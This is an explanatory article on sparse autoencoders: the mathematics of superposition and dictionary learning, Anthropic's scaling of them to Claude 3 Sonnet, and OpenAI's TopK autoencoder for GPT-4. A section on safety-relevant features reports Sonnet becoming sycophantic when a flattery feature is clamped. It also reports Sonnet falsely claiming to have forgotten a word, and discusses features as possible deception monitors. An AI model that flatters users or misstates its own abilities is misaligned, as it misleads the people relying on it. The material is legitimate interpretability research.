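# Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Production Models and the Golden Gate Claude Demonstration

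## What sparse autoencoders do, and why their scaling was in doubt

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, to split those numbers into parts that a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In 2022 and 2023 researchers tried it on language models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. At the start of 2024, nobody knew whether it would work on models as large as the commercial ones. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and for 24 hours let the public talk to a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI followed two weeks later with an autoencoder for GPT-4.

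### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model is usually a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activations that matter most here come from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

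Researchers learn little from looking at these numbers one at a time. The layers contain neurons, units that each compute a single number, and most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The individual numbers of the residual stream are no better a starting point, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

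The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Word vectors gave early evidence for this, since subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably needs more concepts than that. When concepts outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. A model can get around the limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because a high-dimensional space holds vastly more of them. This causes interference, in which one active concept looks like a faint trace of several others. If most concepts are absent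 from most text, two that interfere will seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five inputs, which stood for concepts, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important inputs were each active only about 5% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This proves that superposition can occur in a trained network, but it is weaker evidence about large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would generalise.

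They were interested partly for safety reasons. To say with confidence that a model will never deceive its users, one would like a complete list of what it represents, including things nobody thought to look for. If each neuron represented one concept, the list of neurons would be that list, but superposition means that neurons and concepts don't match one to one.

One remedy would be to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on this and gave up. A one-neuron example shows why. Suppose text comes in four kinds, A to D, each followed by its own distinct token, and the model's only neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, for a loss of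 about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of text, even without superposition. The remaining option was to take an ordinary model and untangle its activations afterwards.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does the untangling in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Each entry in the long list belongs to one feature, and each feature has a direction of its own in the model's activation space. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude, with the symbols slightly simplified:

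- Encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, or how strongly it fires. The encoder computes it by measuring how well x matches a learned pattern eᵢ, adding a learned offset aᵢ, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation, then adds up the results and a constant b. Training adjusts eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the average loss small over a very large number of activations x.

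The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of x the SAE failed to rebuild. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with feature activations and so encourages the SAE to represent each token with few features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.

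The pentagon also gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A hypothetical model has two-dimensional activations and five concepts, with invented names, and an SAE has learned one feature for each concept. Each feature's direction has length 1, its encoder pattern is the same as its direction, its offset is −0.31, and b is zero. The model processes the word "beurre" in a French recipe and produces the activation (1.31, 0.95).

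| Feature | Direction | Match with x | After offset | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooking | (0.31, 0.95) | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Law | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.50 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Sport | (−0.81, −0.59) | −1.62 | −1.93 | 0 |
| Code | (0.31, −0.95) | −0.50 | −0.81 | 0 |

Two of the five features fire. The decoder adds 1.00 × (1.00, 0.00) to 1.00 × (0.31, 0.95) and gets (1.31, 0.95), which is the original activation. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, and the penalty is 2λ. A reader could not have worked out which features were active from either of the two original numbers alone. The first number, for example, rises for French, cooking and code, and falls for law and sport.

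The example also shows why the penalty is needed. Setting French and cooking to 2 and the other three features to 1 gives the same sum, (1.31, 0.95), because the five directions of a pentagon cancel out. This solution reconstructs the activation equally well, but it implies that the model is representing law, sport and code in the middle of a recipe. Its penalty is higher, at 7λ, so training disfavors it. With more features than dimensions, there are always many ways to reconstruct an activation, and the penalty favors those that use few features. Researchers measure sparsity with L0, the number of features active on a token, which is 2 when only French and cooking are active.

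### Linear probes and steering vectors

Researchers could already find a direction for a concept with less computation than a sparse autoencoder requires, provided they knew which concept they wanted. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To build a probe for French, a researcher collects activations from French and non-French text, labels them, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the total into a prediction.

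A probe that scores well shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists other complaints from critics, including poor baselines and the choice of classifier.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards some concept. Researchers usually compute it by taking the activations on text that has the concept and subtracting those on text that lacks it. The gender direction that Elhage and colleagues mention is also found by subtraction, as the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". An SAE can supply steering directions too. In the toy example, raising the cooking feature by 1 means adding (0.31, 0.95) to the activation.

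Both tools need someone to choose the concept and, usually, to gather examples of it. An SAE instead learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations, and people find out afterwards what the features respond to. This was the main attraction for anyone worried that a model might represent things nobody had thought to test for, and it is also why an SAE takes so much more compute.

### From synthetic data to a one-layer model

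The mathematics of sparse dictionaries is decades old. Its application to superposition in language models took shape in December 2022, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They first tested the method on synthetic data built from 512 known random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. Somewhat to their surprise, a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

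For a real language model with six layers and 31 million parameters, the diagnostic plots looked quite unlike those from the synthetic data, and the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right dictionary. They very tentatively estimated that this small model had over 100,000 concepts, and warned that at that ratio of concepts to model size, the method might cost more than training the models it was meant to explain. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate because people read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

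Sharkey's retrospective also points to a flaw in the penalty, which pulls every activation below its proper value. A reader's comment beneath it gives an example in which a single feature has to reconstruct the number 2, with λ set to 1. The loss, (2 − f)² + f, is smallest at f = 1.5, so the SAE's value is too low even though it has found the right feature.

By September 2023 the results on real models were better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score each feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from sample text, then had a language model use the description to predict where the feature would fire on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A feature for the letter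 W scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so that description had no predictive value. On average, the SAE features scored higher than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the components found by two standard statistical methods.

But the SAE's lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 one of the statistical methods matched it, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs or the grading worked less well in late layers, since late features may make most sense through their effect on the output, which the grading did not take into account.

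Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity* the following month. They thoroughly studied one very small model, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096. One of its features fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron is nearly as specific to Arabic; the best match responds to a mix of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, a kind of causal evidence that a probe cannot provide. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and found a very similar feature in it, with a correlation of 0.91.

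They say they picked that feature because it was easy to check. The evidence for the dictionary as a whole is broader but weaker. A human rater, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, scored the features as much more interpretable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable features. However, more than half of Nanda's features hardly ever fired and had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

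### The doubt at the end of 2023

Bricken and colleagues illustrated the cost of scaling SAEs with a layer 10,000 numbers wide and a dictionary 100 times as large. That dictionary would have a million features, each with 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, so studying a single layer of a single model would take about 20 billion parameters. (A linear probe on the same layer would have about 10,000.) An SAE can only learn features for concepts that appear in its training data, so learning rare ones might require a good part of the text used to train the model. The team thought it plausible that the autoencoder could end up more expensive than the model. No one knew how the right number of features, or the right amount of data, would grow as models grew.

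Even with enough money, the method might not have worked on larger models. In a one-layer model, each feature acts on the output almost directly and in a nearly linear way, which makes such a model unusually well suited to finding concepts as directions. Bricken and colleagues conceded that this made their results less likely to carry over to deeper models, but they were reassured by what Cunningham's team had found in Pythia. That evidence was limited, because Pythia-410M is also a small model, and the method's fading lead in later layers suggested that it might do worse in deeper models. Looking back in 2024, Templeton and colleagues described the open question as whether engineering difficulties or "more fundamental differences in how large models operate" would stop the method from generalising.

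Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 paper, *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, was optimistic, saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Given the evidence at the time, this was a forecast. The paper itself is more guarded. It says that the researchers were to some extent "wandering in the dark", with no systematic way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, and that even a perfect dictionary would contain far more features than people could read.

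Whether SAEs could scale mattered greatly for safety, because the models that might deceive someone or help with something dangerous are the large ones people use, and a method confined to one-layer transformers could not inspect them. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern after the 2023 paper was that SAEs might never scale feasibly to the best models, and so would have nothing practical to offer AI safety.

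## How Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues addressed the question of scale in a long paper published on Anthropic's research site on 21 May 2024. They had trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, and the largest SAE had about 34 million features. They used the same fine-tuned version of Sonnet that customers had been using since March. Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, so some plots have no units and outsiders cannot work out what the experiment cost.

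The method had changed little since 2023. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw few innovations beyond the size of the model. Most of the changes were to the training, because the 2023 procedure tended to fail with large dictionaries.

### Training the autoencoders

An SAE decomposes activations from one place in the model, and the team chose the residual stream halfway through. It has fewer dimensions than the layers of neurons, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run there, and they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting abstract concepts. They were also worried about what they call cross-layer superposition, where a model may compute a concept partly in one layer and partly in the next. An SAE trained on either layer would then capture only part of the concept. The residual stream at least combines the parts computed in earlier layers.

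The activations came from text resembling part of Sonnet's original training data. This text included no images and none of the user-and-assistant conversations Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model.

Before training, the team multiplied all the activations by a single constant, chosen so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions in the stream. Without this step, if one model's activations were twice as large as another's, its squared error would be four times as large but its L1 penalty only twice as large, so the same λ would penalize it less relative to the error. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the month before, the rescaling is meant to make a given λ equally strong on models of different sizes. Researchers can then tune λ on a small model and use the same value on a larger one.

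For Sonnet they set λ to 5. (The PDF of the paper prints "5³", but the 3 is a footnote mark.) The notes include results that show what this number controls, from SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| λ | Features active per token (L0) | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

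The last column shows how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features for a person to read but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The mathematics doesn't determine the right balance. The team chose a penalty coefficient of 5 because SAEs with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable features.

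The training change that Anthropic considered most important involves the factor ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty. In 2023 the team had forced every direction to have length 1. Now they let the lengths vary, and without this factor, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. For example, a contribution of 2 units can come from an activation of 2 and a length of 1, or from an activation of 0.02 and a length of 100. A penalty on activations alone would be 2λ in the first case and 0.02λ in the second. With the length included, the penalty is 2λ in both cases. After training, the researchers can rescale every direction to length 1 without changing the SAE's output.

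They also started each run with λ at zero and raised it over the first 5% of the training steps. Large dictionaries trained with the old recipe had often ended up with a higher loss, many dead features, or many nearly identical features. The team could now reach several million features on various models and still see the loss fall.

### Scaling laws and the three dictionaries

The compute needed to train an SAE on a given model is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, doubling the features means halving the steps. An SAE with too many features will not train for long enough, but having too few limits what it can represent, however long it trains.

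The team trained many SAEs with different numbers of features and training steps, and noted which combination gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The results followed power laws. Each time compute grew by a given factor, the lowest loss fell by a roughly constant factor, and the best numbers of features and steps each rose by a constant factor, with features rising somewhat faster. Extrapolating these trends let the team choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run without trial and error at full scale. They used a similar trend to predict the best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, then tried a narrow range of values around the prediction and kept the best.

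AI companies plan the training of language models in much the same way, and Anthropic said that this experience had carried over to the SAEs. The power law resolves part of the doubt from 2023, since it shows that more compute predictably lowered the loss over the range the team tested. But it describes only loss, and the team had already warned in its April notes that the link between an SAE's loss and its usefulness is imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale.

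The three finished dictionaries had these sizes, with a feature counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has about 12 million usable features, because nearly 22 million of its units were dead. The month before, Anthropic had reported fewer than 1% dead features with this training method. Dead features evidently became a problem again in the larger dictionaries trained on Sonnet, and Templeton's team expected better training procedures to reduce their number.

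In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest, that was at most one in 39,000 of the live features. That is still a lot of features for a person to read, and Burget noted that the usual rule of thumb was 20 to 100 active features per token. Joseph Bloom, who had trained open SAEs for GPT-2, replied that the right number might be higher for some models and warned against treating the rule as an end in itself.

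The SAE reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of Sonnet's activations at that layer. This left up to 35% unexplained, and the features don't show what that part contains.

### Testing the interpretations

A low loss doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features, so the team tested interpretability separately. To support a proposed interpretation of a feature, they wanted to show that the concept is present whenever the feature fires, which they call specificity, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match.

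The team began with four features that had simple interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text matched the interpretation on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant that the concept was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 that it was only vaguely related or not near the token that activated the feature, 2 that it was loosely related to that token or related to the text around it, and 3 that the feature had cleanly identified the concept. The team checked some of the ratings by hand.

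Strong activations scored very well, but weak ones often did not. For example, the transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The team suggested that a weak activation might represent low confidence or a distant relation to the concept. They also suggested that the SAE might not have properly separated two concepts, or that the interpretation might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only in weak activations.

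This matters because weak activations are very common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a close reading from soon after publication, points out that the bridge feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale. It estimates from the graph that fewer than 10% of the activations are strong enough to justify the feature's name. Burget would trust the features only above about 0.3 or 0.4 of their maximum activation.

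Templeton's team had already argued that the largest activations influence the model most, and that rounding small ones down to zero improves specificity without adding much reconstruction error. That is a good defence if the aim is to understand what Sonnet is mainly doing on a given token, but a weaker one for a safety monitor. Someone who wants to raise an alarm whenever a particular feature fires must choose a threshold, and the critic argues that a low threshold will bring many false alarms while a high one will miss real cases.

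The team had less evidence on the reverse question of how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. They could not find a scalable way to measure this, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. They did check that the bridge feature fires on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, and the other three features fire on relevant images, even though the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

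Those four features were little evidence about the rest of the dictionary, since the team had chosen them for their simplicity. So the researchers also drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and used Claude 3 Opus to score each with the same kind of explain-and-predict test that Cunningham's team had used on Pythia. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. They also scored higher for specificity than neurons from the previous layer. When the team examined 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

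The team tested whether the SAE was rediscovering neurons by correlating a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. If a feature were a copy of one earlier neuron, reading that neuron directly would take much less computation. For 82% of the features tested, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and its content bore almost no resemblance to the feature's.

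*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calls a correlation of 0.3 between a feature and a neuron surprisingly high, because a simulation with random numbers never got above 0.02. Features and neurons belong to the same model and process the same text, so they will be more alike than random numbers are. But at a correlation of 0.3, the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature (0.3 squared), which is far too little for it to serve as a substitute.

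### The code-error feature

The paper's best-worked example is a feature from the 1M dictionary. The team found it using a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", with "right" misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fires almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

The team ruled out several explanations of what the feature represents. It fires on the same typo in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It doesn't fire when "rihgt" appears in walking directions written in English, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fires on code with no typo, such as a division by zero or a request to repeat a word minus one times. The passages that activate it most include array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and programs that exit with an error code. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they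 suspected that other features cover other kinds.

This evidence shows only what the feature responds to. To find out whether Sonnet uses it, Anthropic's researchers clamped it, holding it at a fixed value while the model ran. With the feature at three times its maximum, they gave Sonnet a correct version of the function and a call to add 1 and 2. Sonnet continued the text with an invented error message. They then set the feature to minus five times its maximum and supplied the version with the typo, which would normally have led Sonnet to predict an error. Sonnet answered 3, as though the code worked. When they added the Python prompt for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function with the typo corrected.

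The negative case is more convincing because almost any large disturbance could make a model produce an error, but making it ignore a bug and still add correctly takes something more specific. The rewriting result is fragile, and the team say it depends on details of the prompt.

A second feature tracks what code does. It fires on a function's name when the function adds numbers, but not when a function with the same name multiplies them. It also fires on a function that merely calls another function that adds. When the team clamped the feature and asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

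These demonstrations each use one prompt and a strength that the team selected, and the paper gives no success rate across features. Outsiders cannot repeat them on Sonnet, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main claims with open SAEs for the publicly available model Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and they had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes. Because their results come from a different model and different SAEs, they don't refute the code-error case, but they do suggest that one shouldn't assume it is typical.

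### Intermediate steps in the Kobe Bryant prompt

If features correspond to what a model is computing, some of them should represent intermediate steps toward an answer. The team tested this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". The prompt names only Bryant, so Sonnet presumably has to connect him with Los Angeles, Los Angeles with California, and California with its capital.

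The direct way to find out which features matter is ablation: set one feature to zero on one token, run the rest of the model, and see how far the score for "Sacramento" falls relative to a plausible wrong answer, "Albany". This takes a separate run for every active feature on every token. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, is

attribution of feature i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the gap between the two scores changes as one nudges the activation in each dimension. A feature gets a high attribution if it is active and points in a direction that favours Sacramento over Albany. Attribution treats the later layers as if they were linear, so it's only an approximation. On the team's two worked examples its correlation with the true ablation effects was about 0.8. For the activation alone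 it was 0.12.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th, so a search for the most active features would probably have missed both. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

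These features might activate whenever someone mentions Bryant, whatever the question. To test this, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, for which the expected answer is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected, because the answer no longer depends on the state.

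The researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. When they use a different wrong answer for comparison, the method can find vaguer features related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, it found mainly features that represent the words of the input or output, and no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases Sonnet computes the intermediate steps before or after the middle layer, where this SAE can't detect them. The example therefore shows that an SAE can expose intermediate steps in a production model, but not how often it will.

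### Which concepts get a feature

Safety researchers would like to know what a dictionary leaves out. The team took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each concept had its own feature. They gave Sonnet a prompt ending in the concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A human rater then decided whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. An explanation that mentioned only physicists of the mid-20th century would not qualify a feature as one for Richard Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough.

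The more common a concept was in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own feature, and the cut-off was similar in all four categories. Larger dictionaries had a lower cut-off. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when it made up about 1/N of the training tokens, though the measured threshold was slightly lower in all three dictionaries. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live features, 1/N is one token in 12 million. When the team plotted the chance of having a feature against frequency multiplied by N, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

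By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The team reasoned that if a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. Since training compute scales with features multiplied by steps, it would then grow with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is a factor of about 83, so training would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute.

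The team speculated about a connection with Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If concepts follow this law and an SAE learns the N most common, the rarest one it learns will have a frequency proportional to 1/N, which is the pattern they found. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the idea some support. In that paper, SAEs that allocated tokens among features according to Zipf's law preserved over 10% more of the model's performance than those that allocated them equally. SAEs for image models can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes some that learned no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such birds in the data.

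The 34M dictionary is an incomplete list of what Sonnet has learned. For example, Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers tested the rule only on concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted them with a simple text search, which miscounted words such as "lead". The SAE's training text also resembled Sonnet's own, so they could not tell whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's to get its own feature. If the SAE's data matters, training it on more text about a rare but dangerous concept might produce a feature for that concept. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though someone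 searching the dictionary for New York might well not find it.

Larger dictionaries add rare concepts and also divide concepts from smaller dictionaries into more features, which the team calls feature splitting. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4M has two, and the 34M has eleven narrower ones. The 4M and 34M dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

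### Safety-relevant features

The team searched the millions of features for ones connected with ways an AI system might do harm. They typically started with one or a few prompts on a subject and looked at which features fired. They found features for security holes in code, racist claims, scam emails, biological weapons, power-seeking, secrecy and deception, among others.

One feature fires on extravagant flattery, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". To test it, the researchers told Sonnet that they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". By default, Sonnet politely replied that the saying is old and well known. When the researchers clamped the feature to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the saying one of the greatest utterances in history and the user an unmatched genius.

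Anthropic pointed out that the sycophancy feature shows that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be. Any model trained on enough fiction needs some way to represent flatterers in order to follow stories about them. Templeton's team similarly distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. In their view, the existence of such features alone should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are. They thought it more useful to ask when the features activate, for example while a user is getting round a model's safeguards or when someone asks the model about its goals.

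The team did a preliminary study of which features fire when Sonnet is asked about itself. They used questions such as "How do you feel?" and filtered out features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for people who say they are fine without meaning it, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team also urged caution in interpreting these results, since a feature for harmful AI might fire, for instance, when Sonnet explains that its training was meant to make it harmless.

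In the case closest to a practical use, the researchers gave Sonnet a word and told it to forget the word. A transformer can't do this, because the word is still in the text it is processing, but Sonnet said it had. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it was unable to forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

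Anybody might have thought to look for the honesty feature. The inner-conflict feature is more interesting because the team say they might not have predicted its role, and finding the unexpected was the main reason to prefer an SAE to a linear probe. But the experiment is a very limited test of lie detection. It used one prompt, and the researchers knew beforehand that the answer would be false. They did not measure how often the feature fires when Sonnet is telling the truth or how often it is inactive when Sonnet says something untrue, and a detector would need both rates.

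Anthropic's team acknowledges that its work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

It is also unclear how dependable the search for features is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, in the paper's lists of safety-relevant features, only 7 of the 22 from the 1M dictionary had a counterpart among those from the 34M dictionary. If a feature can disappear when the dictionary grows, finding an important one may be partly luck. Another reader objected that the lists were never meant to be exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance that the 34M dictionary contained at least some of the missing features. That seems likely, since many of the missing concepts, such as political revolution, are common, but only Anthropic could check.

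### Limitations the team stated

Some of the shortcomings looked easy to fix. The text used to train the autoencoders contained no conversations, although Sonnet is designed for them, and the team planned to add some. They were somewhat encouraged that the features worked on conversations and images anyway.

Finding all of Sonnet's features was a much harder problem. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. A partial dictionary was feasible, but they expected that finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, which they called untenable. Burget illustrated the point with a guess that the model has 100 layers, in which case someone would have to do all of this work 100 times and then analyse the results. The team hoped for SAEs that needed less compute or could learn rare concepts from less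 data.

Training the SAEs on the residual stream only partly avoided cross-layer superposition. If a later layer computes part of a concept, that part is not yet in the stream at the model's halfway point, so an SAE trained there cannot recover it. The team regarded this as a fundamental problem with no known solution. Features alone also do not explain how Sonnet gets from one to the next. That would require tracing the connections between them, which the team expected to be difficult because of interference between the model's weights.

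The L1 penalty still made activations too small, a flaw known as shrinkage. The team believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs and that adding features or compute would not fix it.

Perhaps the deepest problem, left over from 2023, was that the team still had no sure way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They did not know how to balance accuracy against sparsity or how to recognise a good balance, and the standard measures did not always track interpretability. The team had already tried to cure shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations. The resulting SAEs scored better on the standard measures, but their features were harder to interpret, and the team did not know why.

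## How OpenAI trained an autoencoder on GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers eliminated shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty. On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. Templeton's team had written mostly about the meaning of individual features, while Gao's team concentrated on how to train a dictionary and how to judge its quality, a question Anthropic had left open.

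The paper came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer existed when it was published. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never got anything close to that and that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, are among the paper's nine authors, and both left OpenAI in the month before publication (Willison, 2024, *6th June 2024*). Jeffrey Wu, who managed the core researchers on the project, had also left by late August, according to Fortune (2024).

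### Replacing the penalty with TopK

The L1 penalty keeps most features silent, but it also shrinks the ones that fire. Gao's team got the first effect without the second by using an activation rule called TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. In the notation used for Claude:

- Encoder: fᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) for the k features where this is largest, and 0 for all the others
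- Decoder: the same as before
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

The number k now fixes the sparsity, and the loss contains only reconstruction error. For the single feature that had to reconstruct the number 2, the loss is (2 − f)², which is smallest at f = 2 instead of f = 1.5.

To check that real SAEs behave this way, the team froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Even with corrected values, the L1 SAEs reconstructed less well than the TopK SAEs, so shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

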